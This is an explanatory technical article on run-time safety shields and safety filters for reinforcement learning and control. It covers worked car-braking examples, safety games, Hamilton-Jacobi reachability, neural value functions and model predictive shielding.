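# Safety shields in control and reinforcement learning: how they correct actions, and what they cost in progress

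## What a safety shield does

A safety shield is a run-time component that sits between a controller and the system it drives. It checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to a failure no later action can prevent. Engineers attach shields to controllers whose behaviour they cannot fully verify, especially those that have learned by trial and error. The shield's designer needs a model of what is dangerous but does not have to work out how to do the task well, which is often harder. Because the shield is built only to prevent failures, it does not help complete the task and can hinder it.

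Components that do the same job go by several names. Computer scientists usually call them "shields" and control engineers usually call them "safety filters", though usage varies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "safety filter" only for a component that changes the proposed action as little as possible, and "runtime assurance" for one that hands control to a trusted backup. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), "shield" in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, may mean a controller that an algorithm derives from a logical specification.

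### The loop

A system's state is a list of quantities that suffices to predict what it will do next. For a car driving straight at a wall with no room to steer, the state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. An action (control engineers also say "control input" or "command") is whatever the controller can set at a given moment, here the acceleration or braking. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d below zero, where the bumper has gone into the wall. Stopping with the bumper just touching the wall, at d = 0, does not count as failure.

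The nominal controller is the controller that pursues the task. An engineer may have written it by hand, or it may come from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city cells. When the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell with probability p, and the wind carries it into a building with probability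 1 − p. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, so it crashes the drone in some of its trials.

A shield changes one step in this loop. At the start of each cycle, the shield and the nominal controller both receive the current state. The controller proposes an action, and the shield tests it. If the action passes, the shield sends it to the system unchanged; otherwise, it sends a different action. The system then moves to its next state and the cycle repeats, many times a second in a vehicle. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) describe the shield as a monitor that tests the action and an intervention scheme that picks the replacement. Both rely on a fallback controller, whose only purpose is to keep the system safe. The car's fallback controller applies full braking.

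A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. A post-shield corrects the chosen action, as just described. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions beforehand and gives the agent a list of those that remain, so the agent never proposes anything unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines both as functions. A pre-shield takes a state and returns a set of actions. A post-shield takes a state and an action, and returns that action if it is safe or the output of a user-supplied fallback function if it is not. The fallback can simply brake, or it can select the least risky action available or the safe action that the agent rates most highly.

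The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learning algorithm, but it only works with algorithms that can accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any controller, including one that has finished learning and wasn't designed for a shield. If a post-shield is used during learning, however, the designer must decide whether to assign the reward to the action the agent proposed or to the one the shield executed, and this affects what the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a compromise in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield picks its own action only if every ranked action is unsafe.

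### The car and the wall

For anything with momentum, checking only whether the proposed action would put the system into the failure set at the next step catches the danger too late. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, its maximum braking b is 5 m/s², and the shield runs ten times a second. At constant speed the car gets one metre closer to the wall per cycle, so a one-step test lets it keep going until the wall is a metre away or less. Even with full braking from one metre, the car hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s.

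The right test follows from the stopping distance. Braking at b brings a speed of v down to zero in v/b seconds. The average speed during that time is v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b) before it stands still. It can therefore avoid the wall exactly when

d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the right-hand side is 10 m. A car 9 m from the wall can therefore no longer avoid a crash, although a detector that checks only for collisions would not flag it yet. Even under full braking, the car hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. *A Nonlinear Car-following Controller Design Inspired By Human-driving Behaviors* (2022) rearranges the same relation to find the deceleration required in a situation, which is the squared speed divided by twice the remaining distance. For the car at 9 m, that is about 5.6 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver.

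The states that satisfy the inequality form a safe set. A safe set contains no failure states, and from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in the set. Control theorists call this second property controlled invariance. Under full braking, d and v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them stays constant until the car stops, and a car that starts with enough room keeps enough room. Since no action slows the car faster than full braking, this is also the largest possible safe set, called the maximal safe set, and outside it failure can no longer be ruled out. Hsu and colleagues warn against confusing being in a safe set with not having failed yet, and give the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Algebra was enough to find the car's safe set, but most systems need algorithms, which the next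 section describes.

Once the safe set is known, the shield can go back to looking one step ahead, provided it checks whether the next state lies in that set. If the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the nominal controller keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², one cycle of 0.1 s would bring the car to 10.99 m at 10.2 m/s. It would need 10.40 m to stop from that speed, so the shield allows the action. A second cycle of the same acceleration would bring it to 9.96 m at 10.4 m/s, where it would need 10.82 m, so the shield blocks the action. Coasting would also leave too little room to stop. If the shield substitutes full braking, the car ends the cycle just under 10 m away at 9.7 m/s, needing 9.41 m. Braking at about 2.1 m/s² would have been just enough, so a pre-shield would have allowed the controller to choose any braking level from there up to 5 m/s². Which level a post-shield should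 choose is a separate question, because full braking is the simplest option but also the most disruptive.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) argue by induction that a shield that starts with a verified safe action will always have another. Their verification accepts an action only if every state it could lead to meets the safety requirements and has at least one verified action. Taking a verified action therefore guarantees another at the next step, for as long as the system runs. If somebody switches the shield on when the car is already at 9 m, there is no safe action to start from, and the shield can at best soften the impact.

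Real traffic readily produces such states. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians and stationary cars into recorded driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path and 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead. An object half a second ahead of a car at steady speed is v/2 metres away. Even with strong braking at 8 m/s², the stopping distance exceeds v/2 above 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h, and the recorded speeds ran up to 40 km/h. A shield that could only brake therefore could not have prevented some of these collisions. Many others were avoidable, but the six learned driving models in the test mostly failed to avoid them too. Even in the best case, a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the planned trajectories were unsafe. Excluding the scenes where a collision was unavoidable barely changed how much the models' reactions improved safety. Shields are meant for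 nominal controllers like these, but they need to receive the right state. A shield can act on the distance to a pedestrian only if a sensor has reported the pedestrian.

### Safety and liveness

"Never hit the wall" and "get to the wall" are different kinds of requirement. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard formal definition of this distinction, which Leslie Lamport had described informally in 1977. They treat one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable sequences.

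A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could make the run acceptable, so one can point to when the violation happened, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite stretch of behaviour has at least one continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can prove a violation, however long the good thing has failed to appear.

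A car that stays parked 50 m from the wall forever satisfies the safety property, because its distance from the wall never drops below zero. If its task is to eventually come to rest within a metre of the wall, it fails this liveness property, but an observer could never confirm the failure because the car might still set off later. Adding a deadline turns the task into a safety property. If the car must come to rest within a metre of the wall in 60 seconds, an observer can tell whether it has failed once that time is up. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a deadline in the same way, with a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

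Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Drive up to the wall without hitting it" combines the safety property of never hitting the wall with the liveness property of eventually driving up to it. Proving safety requires showing that some condition, such as d ≥ v²/(2b), remains true once it is true. Proving liveness requires a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the distance still to travel. A safe set supports only the safety proof. For example, the set of all states in which the car is stopped short of the wall is a safe set, but a shield that enforced it would keep the car parked. Shields that also enforce progress need extra mechanisms because they must at some point compel an action when nothing has yet gone wrong.

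### Correctness and minimal interference

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) sets two requirements for a shield. Correctness means that the shielded system satisfies the safety property whatever the nominal controller does. Minimal interference means that the shield changes the controller's output only when safety requires it, and then as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could keep every car parked, which would be safe but useless.

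Bloem and colleagues give the example of a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A circuit that always kept both lights red would satisfy both rules. Their shield instead changes the output only in the four combinations of emergency signal, highway light and farm light, out of eight, that break a rule. The light controller may also have elaborate logic for traffic flow, pedestrians and the time of day, and the shield leaves its output unchanged whenever it breaks no rule.

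Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield for reinforcement learning meets both standards, relative to a simplified model that lists everything the surroundings might do. The shield blocks an action only if the model allows some development that would later force a violation. In one of their examples, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second drains away, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of the largest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. If a litre a second were draining, opening the valve at 94 litres would do no harm, but the shield would still forbid it. The shield interferes as little as it can given what the model rules out. A vaguer model would make it stricter, and it would still count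 as minimally interfering.

According to Hsu and colleagues, an ideal shield uses the maximal safe set and overrides only actions that would leave it immediately. The designer of the nominal controller can then ignore safety, and the best performance compatible with safety remains attainable. They add that nobody can compute such a shield for most robots of practical interest. Working shields use a smaller safe set and so lose some permissiveness, which is the share of the controller's safe behaviour that a shield leaves unchanged. A cautious engineer might require d ≥ v²/b, twice the stopping distance. That shield is also correct, but at 10 m/s it intervenes 20 m from the wall, whereas the ideal one intervenes at 10 m.

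Neither standard requires the car to reach its destination. Minimal interference means the shield leaves the controller alone when its actions are safe. But if the controller keeps proposing unsafe actions, the shield may keep replacing them indefinitely, meeting both standards at every step while the car makes no progress.

Correctness also separates shielding from the two other common ways of making reinforcement learning safer. Penalising unsafe actions discourages them but does not rule them out. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, an unshielded car penalised for every crash was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded car never crashed. A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so it can still allow risky actions. In a small example from *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), the best policy within the limit takes the risky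 action half the time, whereas a classic shield would block it every time.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a shield predates the term. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied a "supervisor" that keeps a process, such as a manufacturing line, within a specification by disabling events. Disabling every possible event would often solve the problem trivially, so the theory asks for the "maximally permissive" solution, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in their history of the field, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. A supervisor that only disables events is close to a pre-shield. Bloem and colleagues later introduced shields that replace outputs, for use in hardware. Some earlier run-time monitors halted an offending program, but a circuit that must produce a signal at every tick cannot halt. Two years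 later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in work that appeared at a conference in 2018. Control engineers had meanwhile developed similar devices by studying differential equations and pursuit games, and Hsu and colleagues grouped these under the name "safety filter" and showed how much structure they share. According to Pranger and Könighofer, shielding has seen limited use in reinforcement learning, chiefly because it requires someone to build a model and the standard software offered no easy way to add a shield.

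## Computing the states from which failure can still be avoided

Given a model of the system, an engineer can compute the maximal safe set before the system runs. The two exact methods work backward from the set of failure states. They add every state from which no action reliably keeps the system out of that set at the next step, and repeat until the set stops growing, at which point the remaining states form the maximal safe set. For models with finitely many states, computer scientists do this by solving a game. For continuous quantities such as distance and speed, control engineers solve an equation for how close the system must come to failure.

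### The safety game

A safety game has two players: the agent and the environment, an imaginary opponent that decides everything the agent does not control. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) defines a game as a finite set of states, a starting state, a list of moves for each player, a rule that gives the next state once both have moved, and a set of safe states. The agent wins if the game stays in the safe states forever. The winning region contains the states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, so it is the same as the maximal safe set.

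The designer turns a Markov decision process into a game by deleting the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the possible outcomes. In the delivery-drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the wind blows from the southwest. When the drone flies north from cell 3A, the environment chooses whether it arrives in 3B or the wind pushes it northeast into 4B.

The algorithm starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only the failure states. On each pass, it adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. It stops when a pass adds nothing. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

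On the drone's grid, cells 5A and 5B are buildings. From 4A, flying north leads to 4B or 5B, and flying east leads to 5A or 5B. Either action can lead to 5B, so the first pass adds 4A to the dangerous cells. From 3A, north leads to 3B or 4B, and east leads to 4A or 4B. Either action can lead to 4B, so if one pass adds 4B, the next adds 3A. The article draws the dangerous cells in three boxes, from which the environment can force a crash in one, two and three steps respectively. The computation doesn't use the likelihood of a gust, so a cell from which the wind could force a crash once in a million flights counts as no less dangerous than the others. Only shields that tolerate a small probability of failure treat such a cell differently.

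The order of moves also matters. The drone chooses a direction before the wind blows, so the algorithm checks whether every action could be followed by wind that leads to failure. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the environment moves first, so a state is dangerous if some environment move leaves the system with no safe action.

Once the passes stop, the shield's table lists, for each state outside the dangerous set, the actions after which no reply from the environment leads into that set. Every such state has at least one of these actions, because otherwise the algorithm would have added the state to the dangerous set. An agent that follows the table therefore never runs out of allowed actions and never fails. The table is also as permissive as it can be without losing this guarantee, because any action missing from it has a reply that leads to a dangerous state, from which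 the environment can force a failure in a known number of steps.

A single most permissive table exists because safe permissions can be combined. If two shields are both correct, a shield that allows whatever either of them allows is also correct, since each step ends in a state from which one of the two can still avoid failure. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, point out that permissions for liveness properties can't be combined this way. A car can wait one minute, two minutes or ten before setting off and still arrive, but a shield that combined all these permissions would let it wait forever.

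*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates a shield with two drones on a grid. The learning agent flies one of them, UAV-1, to a delivery point and must avoid buildings and the second drone, UAV-2. The shield's model assumes that UAV-2 is trying to collide, so the safety guarantee holds however UAV-2 flies. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for each safety violation and a small penalty for each step. It was trained with and without a pre-shield, and the results were averaged over five runs. The shielded agent never violated safety. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but took much longer.

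The clean safety record follows from the proof, so the experimental finding is the difference in learning speed. That difference depended on the task, because the hard part was avoiding UAV-2 and the shield did that for the agent. Pranger and Könighofer found an even larger gap in a similar grid world with a patrolling adversary, also over five runs. Their shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one still had not learned to evade the adversary by the end of training.

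### Rules about sequences of events

Many safety rules concern sequences of states, not single states as "never enter a building" does. For example, the hot-water tank's valve must hold each setting for three seconds. Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

The algorithm above cannot take a formula as input, so a translation step first turns each safety rule into an automaton. The automaton processes the run one step at a time and moves between finitely many states of its own, some of which are marked safe. A run obeys the rule as long as the automaton stays in its safe states. For the valve, the automaton's state must record the current setting and how long ago it last changed.

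The designer then combines the automaton with the model to form a game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) spells out a construction in which each state of the game pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton. The model and the automaton advance together, and a pair is safe if its automaton state is safe. The game needs both because the water level alone does not determine whether the tank is in danger. At 97 litres, the tank is safe if the valve is shut, but if the valve opened a second ago, it must stay open for two more seconds, which could add 4 litres and overfill the tank.

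Alshiekh and colleagues' combined game for the tank has 602 states, most of them winning. Each additional rule can multiply the number of states. For example, tracking a 30-minute deadline in whole minutes requires an automaton with about 30 states, so the combined game can have about 30 times as many states as the model.

The model can be finite even when the real system has infinitely many states, as long as the model allows everything the real system can do.

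### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so no algorithm can list all its states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes how much distance the car can be sure of keeping from the wall, rather than whether it can avoid the wall. Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs showed that a chase that ends in capture or escape can be restated as a contest over the closest distance between the two parties. The best strategies for this contest are also the best for the chase.

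The method needs a margin function g, which is negative exactly on the failure set. A common choice is the distance to the failure set, and for the car g is simply d, the distance to the wall. The value V(x) of a state x is the smallest margin that occurs along the trajectory from x when the controller does everything it can to keep that smallest margin large. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation that V satisfies when time advances in steps:

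V(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows x under action u. The equation holds because the smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin from the next step on. To account for the worst case of disturbances such as wind, Hsu and colleagues add a minimum over them inside the maximum over actions. The maximal safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. The equation also gives a fallback controller, which always takes the action with the highest value at the next step.

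To solve the equation, a program sets V equal to g everywhere, then applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Each pass accounts for one more future step. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s² and ten cycles a second, the values in metres change as follows.

| Cycles of look-ahead | Car 12 m from the wall | Car 9 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
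| 0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Full braking always leaves the most room, so each entry is the distance that remains after braking for that many cycles. After 20 cycles the car has stopped, so the values no longer change. The car at 9 m looks safe until the look-ahead reaches 14 cycles. Similarly, a drone's cell may be added to the dangerous set only on a later pass.

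In general, a car that brakes fully comes to rest d − v²/(2b) from the wall, so

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b).

V is non-negative exactly when d ≥ v²/(2b), the braking parabola derived earlier with algebra. In continuous time the recursion becomes a differential equation, and we can check V against it. The distance falls at the rate v, so under an acceleration a, V changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). Full braking (a = −b) keeps V constant, and every other action makes it fall. At 10 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces V by 14 metres per second.

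Disturbances shift the parabola. If a wet road might reduce braking to 4 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance is v²/8. At 10 m/s, the shield must then allow 12.5 m for stopping instead of 10 m, even if the road turns out to be dry.

### Beyond six dimensions

V for the car could be worked out by hand, but most systems have no formula for V, so a program has to store its values at the points of a grid. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to Hsu and colleagues, this limits the method to systems with at most six continuous variables. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives the practical limit as typically fewer than six.

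The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 81 points per variable, a problem with three variables has about 531,000 grid points. One with six has about 280 billion, which take more than a terabyte to store at four bytes each. A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, needs thirteen variables for its position, orientation, velocity and rotation, so its grid would have more than 10²⁴ points.

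DeepReach, a widely used alternative, stores the value function in a neural network instead. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the differential equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce this error, called the residual. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) used DeepReach for a rocket with six state variables, which they considered too many for grid methods. Training took about two hours on one graphics card. The rocket had to reach a landing pad within one second, and the same mathematics applies when the controller tries to reach the target set instead of avoiding it.

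Other researchers learn the value function by reinforcement learning, using a discounted version of the equation that gives less weight to the distant future. Discounting stabilises the learning but changes the quantity being learned. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) warns that the resulting safe set may include unsafe states, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that neural approximations generally have no guarantee of correctness.

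How much an error matters depends on its direction. If the network puts the car's value half a metre too low, the shield brakes half a metre early, but if the value is half a metre too high, the shield lets the car get within 9.5 m of the wall at 10 m/s, and even full braking ends in a crash at 2.2 m/s. DeepReach penalises both errors equally during training, as *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out, so unsafe states can pass as safe about as often as safe states pass as unsafe.

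Givens and colleagues bias the errors toward caution. The network outputs a positive amount, which is subtracted from the margin g, so the learned value can never exceed the present margin. The main training penalty applies whenever the residual is above −ε, where ε is a chosen safety margin, and further penalties keep the network from classifying every state as unsafe. They prove that a perfect solution of this shifted problem never overstates the true value and understates it by at most ε times the time horizon. For the car, with an ε of 0.25 m/s and a horizon of 2 seconds, such a solution would be at most half a metre too cautious.

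The proof does not cover trained networks, which are imperfect solutions, so the experiments matter. Givens and colleagues compared their method with DeepReach and one of its successors on four simulated systems, the largest being a quadrotor with thirteen variables. In every setting, their method had the lowest collision rate and the lowest rate of unsafe states labelled safe, and it intervened only slightly more often than the others.

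One remedy is to check the network after training. If its residual does not exceed a bound δ anywhere, the designer can restore the guarantee by also treating every state with a value up to δ times the horizon as unsafe. But the designer can test only finitely many states, so the bound is a probabilistic estimate. Borquez and colleagues also checked their rocket network by sampling, and obtained an error bound that holds with high confidence.

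Learned value functions are being applied to increasingly large problems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. It also applies the method to racing small-scale cars using more than 16,000 input values from the car's own viewpoint, a size at which no grid solution exists for comparison.

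### Smaller models and numerical rules

Finite models can also become too large. Two drones on a grid of 100 by 100 cells have 100 million combinations of positions. If each state also records which of the 10,000 cells is the delivery point, the count rises to a trillion. The delivery point doesn't affect collisions, so the shield's model can leave it out, though a planner looking for the best delivery route would have to keep it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends removing every feature that is irrelevant to safety, and reports that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states.

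Pranger and Könighofer's software computes the risk of every action in every state of the reduced model once, before training, and stores the results in a table. During training, a function written by the user translates each observation into a state of the reduced model. They acknowledge that the software is restricted to small state spaces because it still has to list the states one by one. They plan to use symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by compact logical formulas.

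Designers can also apply the safety game to continuous systems by dividing the state space into cells. Corsi and colleagues do this for a wheeled robot. For each cell and action, their program computes every cell the robot might reach, given disturbances, and the environment then picks one of them. A shield that is correct for the cells is correct for the robot. It may forbid some safe actions, because a whole cell counts as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe. Smaller cells reduce this problem but take longer to compute.

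LTL modulo theories allows statements about numbers, such as x < 10 or y > 9, without dividing the numbers into cells. Here x might be a sensor reading and y a command. In ordinary LTL, the basic statements are true-or-false ones such as "the valve is open". *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) converts a rule containing statements about numbers into an equivalent rule in ordinary LTL, which existing algorithms can solve.

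The conversion must preserve the arithmetic relationships between conditions. Suppose x is below 10, and a rule requires both y > 9 and y ≤ x. Real numbers can satisfy these conditions, for instance x = 9.8 and y = 9.5, but whole numbers cannot, since x is at most 9. A conversion that treated the three conditions as unrelated could produce a shield that relies on a command that does not exist.

Sometimes no shield can enforce all the rules against every possible input, as in the whole-number case above. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) develops ways to explain to the designer why no shield exists.

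### New obstacles

All these computations assume that the failure set is known in advance. A robot exploring a building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each discovery changes the failure set. Computing a new shield on the spot takes time, and preparing one in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because a visible area of 20 by 20 cells allows 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per cell in advance, 400 in the example, assuming each time that the cell holds the only obstacle. When the robot detects the actual obstacles, the program selects the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

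Actions that every individual shield allows can still lead to a dead end. A robot heading for a gap between two obstacles might be able to avoid the left one by swerving right and the right one by swerving left. Each obstacle's shield would let the robot continue, even though it can't avoid both. The program therefore runs the safety-game algorithm again on the remaining actions and removes those that lead to a dead end. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already eliminated most of the bad transitions.

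Because the robot sees only part of its surroundings, the shield treats everything beyond the visible area as an obstacle. It permits only actions after which the robot can stay within that area indefinitely. As the robot moves, a newly visible obstacle may leave the shield computed for the new view with no safe action at the robot's position. The robot then keeps using the old shield until a new one has a safe action. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action under this rule, provided that the obstacles do not move.

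On a personal computer, the preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest cells and 19 minutes with the finest. In 70 randomly generated navigation problems, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it. The robot never collided, though it sometimes got stuck. Speed is still a problem because the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so an adaptation that takes one second would arrive ten steps late.

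## Allowing an action only if a safe fallback remains

A shield can avoid computing the whole safe set by checking, at each step, only the state that the proposed action would lead to. It predicts this state, then simulates the fallback controller from there. If the simulated system reaches a known safe state without failing on the way, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it applies the fallback controller's action.

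For the car, the fallback controller applies full braking, and the known safe states are those in which the car has stopped without hitting the wall. As before, the car travels at 10 m/s and the nominal controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one step of 0.1 s. From 12 m away, the simulated car accelerates, brakes for 21 steps and stops 0.59 m from the wall, so the shield allows the action. From 11 m away, the acceleration would leave 9.99 m, but the car needs 10.40 m to stop. The simulated car hits the wall during its 17th braking step, so the shield brakes instead.

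These answers match those from the formula d ≥ v²/(2b), because nothing stops the car sooner than full braking. Simulation saves computing time, because adding a variable to the state multiplies the size of a grid but barely lengthens a simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives another reason for testing at run time. A shield computed in advance for any surroundings must include the obstacles' positions in the state, whereas a simulation needs only the obstacles that are there.

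### Why a safe plan always remains

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting there, reaches a known safe state within N steps without failing. The proof assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state and that the fallback controller keeps it in the known safe states once it has reached them.

Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the proposed action, the next state is also recoverable, because the simulation checked that it would be. If the shield overrides the action, the fallback controller moves the system one step along a path to a known safe state, so the next state is recoverable and one step fewer remains. By induction, every state the system visits is recoverable, and no recoverable state is a failure.

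The proof holds for any nominal controller, even one that proposes actions at random. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version that covers most types of shield. They note that the fallback controller may never have to act, since the shield only preserves the option of using it.

They also apply the theorem to a robot exploring an unmapped building, whose fallback is to brake to a stop within space its sensors have already found to be free. As with the precomputed shields of Corsi and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if the obstacles do not move.

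### From Simplex to model predictive shielding

The idea of keeping a trusted controller in reserve is older than shielding. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers upgrade the control software of a running system. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system, with a simple, verified one in reserve. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the region where that controller can keep it safe. In the classic design, engineers compute this region beforehand, so the module does not have to simulate the simple controller at run time.

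Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, replaces the precomputed region with the simulation described above. It assumes an exact, deterministic model and sensors that locate the obstacles accurately. The simulation takes at most N steps. If it runs out of time, the shield can treat the action as unsafe, which may hurt performance but not safety.

Most of the design work goes into the fallback controller. The simplest one keeps a resting robot at rest. But it cannot stop a moving robot, so no moving state would count as recoverable and the shield would never let the robot move. Bastani therefore adds a recovery policy that brings a moving robot to rest. For a car, this policy can simply brake hard. For a running robot, which must slow down without falling over, Bastani proposes training the policy with reinforcement learning, starting from states that the nominal controller tends to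 reach.

The recovery policy does not need its own safety proof, because the shield uses it only where a simulation has just shown that it works. A badly trained recovery policy makes the shield intervene more often but does not make the shield unsafe.

Some resting states are unstable, such as a pole balanced upright on a cart, which topples at the slightest push. For these cases, Bastani adds a feedback controller that corrects small deviations, and computes a region around the balance point in which this controller provably keeps the pole up. This region serves as the set of known safe states.

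One simulated path is enough only if the model is exact. If wind or worn brakes can change the outcome within known bounds, the shield can instead compute the set of states the system might reach at each step under the fallback controller. Hsu and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if this whole set avoids failure and ends up inside the known safe states. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances.

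### Planning the fallback at every step

A predictive safety filter has no fixed fallback controller and plans a new fallback at each step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate this as an optimisation problem. Let u_L be the command that the nominal controller proposes and x₀ the current state. The filter looks for a sequence of commands u₀, …, u_{N−1} that

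minimises ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to three conditions:

- each state follows from the previous one according to the model, x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i);
- every state and command stays within its limits;
- the last state, x_N, lies in a terminal set of known safe states.

The filter then applies u₀ and uses the rest of the plan only if necessary later. If some valid plan begins with u_L, the filter applies u_L unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest command that begins a valid plan.

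A predictive filter intervenes more gently than a switch to a fallback controller. When the car is 11 m from the wall, model predictive shielding brakes fully. A predictive filter with a long enough horizon plans to coast for one more step, which leaves the car exactly 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and then brake fully. It selects this plan because coasting is closer to the proposed acceleration.

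Without the terminal set, the filter would only guarantee safety up to the end of the plan. Suppose the plan covers one second and the car is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s. Coasting for the whole second breaks no limit, but it leaves the car 2 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s. Requiring the plan to end in the terminal set rules this plan out, because the car has not stopped by the end.

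The terminal set also ensures that if the filter finds a plan now, another will exist at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. After the filter applies u₀, the remaining N − 1 commands still lead to the terminal set. If some command keeps the system in that set for one more step, adding it to the end gives a valid plan of N steps. For the car, the added command is to stay parked.

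Wabersich and Zeilinger allow a more general terminal set, which the system may leave as long as a known controller keeps it within its limits. The argument above then fails, and the filter may find no full-length plan even though it found one a step earlier. It then plans over a shorter horizon, which must succeed because the rest of the old plan still works. After N steps in a row without a full-length plan, the system has reached the terminal set and the known controller takes over. Hsu and colleagues note that the last valid plan can likewise serve as the fallback whenever the optimisation fails to find a new one.

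All this assumes that the system ends up where the model predicted. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), by the same two researchers, warns that even small deviations can leave the filter without a valid plan. The paper adds a second optimisation problem that permits but penalises violations of the limits on the state. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to states where the original problem can be solved too. A car that a gust has pushed slightly over a speed limit can recover in this way, but not one that is too close to the wall to stop.

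### Weak fallbacks and short horizons

The fallback controller limits which actions a simulation-based shield can allow. If the fallback brakes the car at 2 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², perhaps for passenger comfort, the car needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. The shield therefore intervenes about 25 m from the wall, although 10 m would be enough when braking at 5 m/s².

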